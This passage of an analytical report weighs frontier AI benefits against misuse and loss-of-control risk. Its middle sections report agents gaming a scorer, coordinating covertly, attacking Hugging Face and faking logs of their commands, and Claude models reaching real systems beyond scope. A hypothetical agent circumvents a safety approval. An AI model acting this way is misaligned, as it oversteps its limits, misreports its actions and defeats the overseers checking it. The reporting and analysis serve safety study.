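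Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings, in 113 software projects, in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which led VulnCheck to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings were real. The fixes are the part that outsiders can check, and 202 is a small number compared with the 10,000 discoveries. The comparison isn't a fair measure of those discoveries, though, because the ledger lists only vulnerabilities that Anthropic has disclosed, and slow human review delays disclosure.

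The speed of repair matters because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is discovered, while a defender benefits only after someone has written a patch and people have installed it. That can take years at a hospital with old equipment. But defenders can examine source code that attackers often cannot see, and a good patch permanently removes a flaw once everyone has installed it. Over time, this leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find.

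The companies' answer is to give defenders a head start. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter in August 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their appeal to use "the defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given a similar timeline in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

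A model is equally good at finding a software flaw for an attacker or a defender, so the benefit and the harm here come from about as close to the same capability as they could. If defenders have a period of advantage, it is because some of them get a strong model before most attackers do. Whether defenders gain more than attackers then depends on who gets access first and how fast people patch the flaws, and a developer controls only the access.

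### Cryptography

Before people adopt a new encryption scheme, cryptographers publish it and other experts spend years trying to break it. Attacking schemes is therefore part of making them. But if someone breaks a scheme that is already in use, everyone who relies on it is exposed. A spy who recorded encrypted messages years ago may also be able to read them, and patching the scheme would not protect those messages.

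AI did the helpful kind of code-breaking first. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing ideal for learning which "post-quantum" codes are weak, because the world is now replacing its older public-key codes with these new ones, which should resist future quantum computers. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green added that some such claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys, but a subtle speed-up like the AES result takes expert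 attention even with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption in everyday use online and reported them to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and Google told officials that AI was progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, asked the companies to pause.

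On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early.

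The statement does not mention a pause. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had agreed to one, but The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, all three had. One source said that Google's research had stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right to see significant findings first. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

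Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argued that modern cryptography is strong because researchers have openly attacked it for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She still accepted that anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed system should be careful about when and how to disclose it. The article notes that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

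Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement, although Reuters reported that they had already stopped. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the case for a pause depends on how far behind rivals are. Her argument is strongest if rivals are close, since a pause would then leave defenders ignorant of what an enemy is about to learn. If the American companies are a year ahead, a pause gives everyone time to change codes, and nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the companies are withholding both their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Outsiders also have to trust the judgement of the NSA, which breaks codes and so has its own reasons for wanting to see the results first.

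### Removing dangerous knowledge in training

Even if one model can be used for both benefit and harm, a developer might try to build a model without the dangerous capabilities. The most direct way is to leave the relevant material out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about dual-use biology and training language models on what remained. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but poorly on questions used as a proxy for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a smaller set of data), as an attacker with access to the weights could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words).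 Knowledge removed after pretraining is much easier to restore, often within a few hundred steps, according to a review of such methods in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026).

The protection had two gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. Running 10,000 steps also costs very little. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that an attacker with suitable texts could reverse the filtering for less than 100 dollars of computing.

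Their own experiment used ESM-2, a different kind of model that learns patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The researchers trained versions of it without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This hardly changed performance on other proteins but reduced it on viral ones, and the loss grew with model size. In one test, which measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved with size 99 percent as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral ones.

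When knowledge is this specific, benefit and harm come only partly from the same capability, since a developer can remove a good deal of virology and keep the rest of biology. But the filter worked unevenly. In the mutation test, it reduced performance mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly at all on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins also restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

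The ease of undoing filtering through fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. To fine-tune a private model, someone has to steal it or persuade its developer to offer fine-tuning as a service. A harder problem is that filtering removes knowledge of a subject for every user, whatever their purpose. Attackers and vaccine designers both want to know how mutations change viral proteins, so a model that can't help attackers with this can't help vaccine designers either.

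Some researchers have tried to get around this by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the developer can then delete those parameters before general release and keep a complete version for trusted users. That solves the vaccine designers' problem, but the developer still creates the dangerous capability and has to guard it.

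Filtering training data is less effective against dangerous abilities that come from general reasoning. Nobody had published the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in the internet's cryptography, so no filter could have removed them, and the models had to work them out. Even if a developer deleted every paper on code-breaking, a model that was still excellent at algebra and programming could probably rediscover much of the subject, and removing its skill at algebra would make it less useful. Finding software flaws also depends on general skill, since a programmer who understands why code works can usually see how it might fail. Amodei's hope of removing a very narrow range of dangerous tasks therefore looks most realistic in biology, where much depends on particular facts, and much less realistic in computer security.

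### Whether narrow systems would be enough

A developer could also avoid general models and build systems that each do one scientific job. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures but cannot hack a computer. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, found that purpose-built biology tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. It cites a 2025 study in which specialised models were better than general-purpose DNA models at predicting gene activity and identifying the mutations that change it, though fine-tuning may close the gap.

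Someone who builds AI mainly to cure disease has to explain why better narrow tools would not be enough. Amodei implies an answer when he describes a country of geniuses. He expects the gains to come from AI that does the whole job of a scientist, including choosing the question, designing the experiment and noticing what everyone else has missed. Protein prediction is one step in that job. Narrow tools will miss most of the benefit if a lack of insight holds medicine back, but if the obstacle is clinical trials and slow experiments, general models will also help less than he expects. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit each approach would capture. The question hardly arises for OpenAI, because the benefit it describes is help with almost any cognitive task, which no narrow system can provide.

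Narrow systems aren't necessarily safe. The 2022 toxicity experiment used very narrow software. Developers usually release specialised biology models with open weights, and according to Maiwald and colleagues these could help someone design a dangerous new pathogen. But each narrow system poses one kind of danger, and a government can write rules for a protein model much more easily than for a general-purpose one. Building only narrow systems would mean giving up a large, uncertain part of the benefit, but it would avoid most of the danger from hacking and loss of control. The companies rarely discuss this option when they present the choice as building general AI or doing without.

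### Separating users instead of capabilities

In practice, the companies build one model and try to control who can do what with it. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes two products, released on November 9, that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Giving users different versions of the same model, or different permissions for it, is called tiered access. By using it, Anthropic concedes that benefit and harm come from the same capability, because it has created the dangerous capability and is relying on the controls around it.

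A company decides how strong those controls must be using capability thresholds set out in a published safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. The version described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) works roughly as follows for biology.

1. OpenAI decides in advance what level of ability would be dangerous. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
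2. Staff test the model, using methods meant to bring out the most it can do. A model that merely refuses to answer has not shown that it lacks the ability.
3. The company compares the results with the threshold.
4. If the model has reached "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment, and must protect the model against theft during development. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model.
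5. OpenAI releases the model if it considers the safeguards sufficient, and otherwise holds it back.

The fixed comparison with 2021 is useful because it stops the company from excusing each model by pointing to the last one. Judging what counts as "meaningful" help is hard, and the company that makes this judgment wants to sell the model. The eight-week laboratory trial produced a best estimate of 1.4 times, with a range that included no effect, so a reasonable person could read the result either way.

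METR counted twelve companies with policies of this general kind in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. Some terms have changed since, including Anthropic's commitments about when it would pause.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, its highest threshold. It said it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Reaching the threshold therefore delayed wider access to those abilities without blocking the model's release.

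The drawbacks of tiered access fall mostly on honest users. Safeguards cannot detect a user's intentions, so one strict enough to stop a clever attacker will also block some virologists. A scientist at a large institute can apply for the less restricted model, but a student, an independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country the company doesn't know well may have nobody to vouch for them.

In cybersecurity, unequal access to AI tools affects who gets hurt. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 with access to Mythos Preview, if they met certain conditions. Organisations that maintain widely used software can protect many others, because their patches reach everyone who uses it. But those patches don't fix a water company's own badly configured system. The organisations that most need the best defensive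 tools tend to be the least able to qualify for them, and attackers can choose the weakest target.

Customer checks also miss some of the people they should stop. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* singles out insiders, who are already authorised and can evade both verification and monitoring. The separation is also temporary. Maiwald and colleagues note that, without better safeguards, open-weight models might keep spreading the dual-use capabilities of frontier models a few months after the originals appear. Tiered access can give defenders those months, which are very useful if they patch software or change codes in that time. It is less clear what anyone could do with a few months' warning of a new way to make pathogens.

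### Government control over releases

In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. Officially its role is small, because the executive order of June 2 lets developers decide whether to show the government their models before release.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which would have been hard to refuse after the government had shown it could take a rival's product off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

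VandeHei found that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thought it smart and proactive on the whole. That view is defensible because the NSA has experts who can test whether a model is good at breaking codes, can see classified evidence about foreign rivals, and doesn't profit when a model goes on sale.

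But a company's safety policy is at least public, so critics can compare it with what the company did. Outsiders cannot do that with the government's reviews. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company whose model the government has blocked may not be free to explain why, and its customers cannot tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or something unrelated to safety.

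## Loss of control as a harm that no user chooses

Customer checks, filters and government reviews of new models all help to decide who may use a model and for what. They rest on the idea that AI is a tool, which does good or harm only when a person uses it. That idea fits misuse, but it fits loss of control poorly, because there the harm comes from the system's own behaviour and perhaps no user wanted it.

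Miller and Selgelid's account of the dual-use dilemma has the same limit, since the "others" whose actions worry them are people. An AI agent also acts when it works out the steps of a task someone has given it, and those steps may include some that nobody would have approved. Amodei's comparison of AI with the human mind fits this behavior better than a comparison with a tool would, since employees also have aims that their employers did not give them.

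### A theft, a leak and an agent

If a thief steals a vial of a dangerous virus from a laboratory and releases it, the thief has chosen the harm, so the remedy is to keep vials away from such people with locks, guards and background checks.

Now suppose there is no theft, but a seal fails and a technician carries the virus home. Background checks would not prevent this, because the technician passed them. Fewer laboratories would help somewhat, and better seals would help a lot. A repair to the seal would also keep working, because a virus does not look for another way out.

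Suppose instead that the laboratory uses an AI agent to order supplies, and a manager tells it to get orders through faster. The slowest step is a safety officer's approval. The agent finds the officer's password and approves the orders itself, and when the officer changes the password, it finds another way around the approval. Neither the manager nor anyone else gave the agent the goal of defeating the safety check.

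Restricting access addresses the theft but does little about the agent, because the manager was an authorised user with a reasonable request, and a filter for bad intentions would not have stopped it. The developer is in the same position as the manager, since it is the first authorised user of any model it builds. It runs the model in training and testing before anyone decides whether to release it, so keeping a dangerous model off the market leaves much of this risk in place.

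Access limits still have some value. When fewer groups hold a model's weights, fewer careless groups hold them. Access limits would also help prevent someone from setting an AI system loose on purpose, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, suggests that a small minority of people who would welcome AI overlords could simply give an AI the drive to preserve itself.

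The direct remedies for harm that nobody chooses are to cut an agent off from the internet, monitor what it does, and be able to stop it. These safeguards resemble the seals on a laboratory that handles viruses, but a capable agent, unlike a virus, may search for ways around them.

### The "cosmic dice" reply

If no user chooses the harm, more depends on the developer, so the steerability premise is especially important here. Amodei defends that premise against people who treat the odds of disaster as fixed, which is the point of his remark about "grim cosmic dice". He says the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. By adding "or required", he concedes that willingness may not be enough. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

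This is a good answer to fatalism, but it shows only that choices change the risk. The case for building AI depends on the stronger claim that the right choices make the risk "very small". In surgery, for example, skill affects the survival rate even in operations where the best surgeon loses half the patients.

The dual-use argument also depends on developers knowing, before they run a powerful system, whether they have chosen well. They can learn a good deal about the risk of misuse by paying people to attack the safeguards and counting how many succeed. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

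Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own, and they sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how those failures arise. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will still be true of much stronger ones.

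### Whether anyone can make the right choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has studied the problem since long before language models existed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no builder, however careful, can make a superhuman system safe with anything like present methods.

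Their argument starts from how developers make these systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, without writing in the model's aims or understanding how the numbers produce the behaviour. Many different inner drives could produce the same good behaviour while a system is weak and closely watched, and training would reward them all equally. The differences would show once the system had options that it lacked in training. By then it might be strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it, so developers would have to succeed on the first real trial.

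On this view, a developer's care hardly affects whether a superhuman system ends in disaster, so the important choice is whether to build one. Amodei could reply that the danger lies in big jumps, and that if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can learn from small failures before a large one is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there must still be a first system that people cannot stop, and that all the earlier failures came from systems they could stop. Neither side can currently settle this by experiment. Good behaviour in weaker models is weak evidence both against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which makes that argument hard to refute, and for Amodei's confidence.

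Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is less certain of disaster. In the same essay, written two years before the incidents of 2026, Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to make a superhuman system behave as its developers intended, but that a method might exist and the world should make a huge effort to find it.

Bengio also explained why instructions may not be enough. If developers give a system a goal and a written safety rule, there is no problem as long as the system can easily reach the goal within the rule. When the two conflict, the system has to search hard for a way to satisfy both, and it tends to find readings of the rule that fit the wording but defeat the purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. People can change a law when someone finds a loophole, but Bengio doubted that they would get many chances to fix the rules for a system cleverer than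 the lawyers.

Bengio divided the task into a technical problem of control and a political problem of coordination. Solving control alone would leave a person, company or government free to use an obedient superintelligence against everyone else. Perfect coordination could in principle make solving control unnecessary, because everyone could agree not to run the risky experiments. If people solved both, he thought there was a good chance of immense benefit.

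A company can work on control in its own laboratories, but it can only influence coordination. If Bengio is right, the risk depends partly on the choices of rivals and governments, not just on one developer's good conduct. Amodei might agree, since he says that the risks depend on "the societies that govern" AI as well as on those who build it. But if steering AI also depends on those societies, the claim that it can be steered gives less support to any single company's decision to build it.

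Much of the disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but that its methods could solve them. To people who think the problems are well beyond those methods, "things look rather grim for everyone."

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did what the supplies agent does in the example, but on a large scale. OpenAI was testing released and unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible because of an oversight.

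Two METR staff members and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on impossible exercises noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within days.

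The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which was enough to cheat on every exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check *how* they obtained the flag. Their chains of thought (the running text in which a model works through a problem) are full of schemes to fool this check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it, but as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

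The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of this search. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their assignment. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. Others learned to make the log of their actions show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such fakes, all of them small tests.

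No user chose any of this. OpenAI had asked for hacking only against practice targets, and there was no malicious customer for a background check to find. This resembles the pattern Bengio described, in which an agent that cannot reach its goal within the rules looks for ways around them.

The incident is evidence both for and against steerability. As Amodei would point out, a more careful developer could have fixed the ordinary mistakes that made it possible, which included impossible exercises and a package store that did not keep its users apart. Better isolation would have stopped the agents from acting together, but it would not have changed what they tended to do when stuck. OpenAI called the main model involved "highly persistent", and persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful on long tasks, so here too the benefit and the danger may be hard to separate.

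The investigation could not establish whether more careful training would have prevented the behaviour. Its agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said separately that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

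The agents were also not rebelling against human control. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post under the same title, notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The attack ended after many of the agents' runs stopped and Hugging Face cut off access. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Slowing development is supposed to give alignment time to improve before AI systems become that capable.

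### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. These cases are milder than OpenAI's because the false instructions excuse much of what the models did.

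That excuse is weaker for a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

How the company explains these events matters for steerability, because a misconfiguration is much easier to fix than a model's faulty aims. In a list of criticisms summarised by Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration was the better explanation. The company later retreated from the letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the events to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness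 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models but had not managed to train them away.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but a developer cannot hold back a model because of behaviour it does not discover until seven months later.

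### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic nonetheless rates the danger as low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, skill at doing harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the harm if it did occur. The rating had been "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

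In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

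If a model is safe only because it is weak, its safety is little evidence about whether models can be steered, because Amodei, Bengio, and Yudkowsky and Soares would all expect a weak model to do limited damage. This kind of safety also disappears as models improve, and Anthropic's business is improving them. The company's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

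The models may already have been close to one such change. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing AI research was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, there is less time to find a better basis for safety than the models' weakness.

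METR's October judgement has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Such a review can find weak arguments in a company's evidence, but not misbehaviour that the company failed to record.

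### Whether alignment training carries over

The most direct test of steerability is whether developers can train a model to behave well in situations outside its training. Loss of control would almost certainly happen in such a situation, because training cannot include a model's first real opportunity to escape correction.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. In one, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, a quite different situation from giving advice. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

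That is evidence for Amodei's view that the details of training matter. The researchers chose one kind of training over another, and the model behaved better in a setting the training had not covered.

Other results are less encouraging. In December Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some methods can carry over well while most do not, but a developer then has to know which kind it has used.

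In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but the model did no better on separate audits. A developer who had only the test might have concluded that the model was safer. Here the audits caught the problem, in models that people can still inspect and retrain. For a system more capable than its examiners, someone would first have to design an audit that the system could not recognise and pass for the wrong reasons.

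## Weighing large benefits against a chance of catastrophe

Building a powerful model carries some risk of catastrophe if developers cannot fully check how it will behave. The net value premise is that the benefits justify this remaining risk. An economist and a philosopher have each tried to calculate whether they do. Their answers range from accepting almost no risk to accepting a 97 percent chance of human extinction, depending mostly on which benefits and whose lives they count.

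### The delay rule

The practical choice is often between building AI now and building it later. Delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the benefits lost by waiting. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate the value of safety research. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

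Suppose, purely for illustration, that waiting one year would lower the chance of AI killing everyone from 10 percent to 9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose also that AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that getting its cures a year later would lead to 31 million more deaths. Under these assumptions, it is better to wait, since 80 million is more than 31 million.

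Suppose that safety research goes more slowly, and a year's wait lowers the risk only to 9.75 percent. Waiting then saves 20 million lives but loses 31 million, so going ahead is better. Waiting is better only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.39 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk nearly that precisely.

The example counts deaths rather than years of life, and the only benefit it includes is preventing deaths. It also leaves out people who are not yet born.

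### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, he assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but also has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year.

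Running the AI is then worthwhile for as long as δ × v is no greater than g, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, δ × v is 0.06, which is less than the growth rate of 0.10, so people should run the AI. At 2 percent, it is 0.12, so they should shut it down immediately.

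As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent.

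The results differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 in Jones's figures and could be worth at most 7, so even infinite wealth would raise its value by only a sixth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later study of the same trade-off, also sets γ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion support doing so.

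Jones's other model has a one-time extinction risk when people adopt AI, and it allows for the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
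| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer life is worth much more than any amount of money, because a person can use only so much wealth in a year and extra years of life are not limited in this way.

Jones offers these models as a way to see which assumptions matter, and calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up". The models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would think extinction worse. They also compare AI only with having no AI at all, which leaves out the option of waiting, though waiting might make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the work to include a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code behind the results on pausing.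 With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written one paper that favours safety over speed and another that mostly favours speed. The first, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), considers how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. Assuming ten billion people per star, Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

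Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically hasten or delay space settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, whereas one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

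Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years of life. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people already have, the limit would be 33 percent.

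The 97 percent result compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by one percentage point, but in the model each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, so it is better to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait in the model is about nine years.

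The 2.5 percent annual death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. In a population of 8 billion it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years. With the real death rate in the same formula, the best choice at a starting risk of 10 percent changes from launching immediately to waiting about four and a half years.

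In Bostrom's more elaborate models, reluctance to gamble with one's life favours a longer wait, and a better quality of life after superintelligence favours a shorter one. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

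The papers give different advice because they count different people. Someone alive today would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, and a good chance of living 1,400 years can outweigh that loss. But extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, nearly all of which could still happen if AI arrived a century late. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to include the perspective that counts future generations but left it out to avoid making the paper even longer. So the later paper does not show that he has changed his mind about future generations.

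### The odds that company leaders have given

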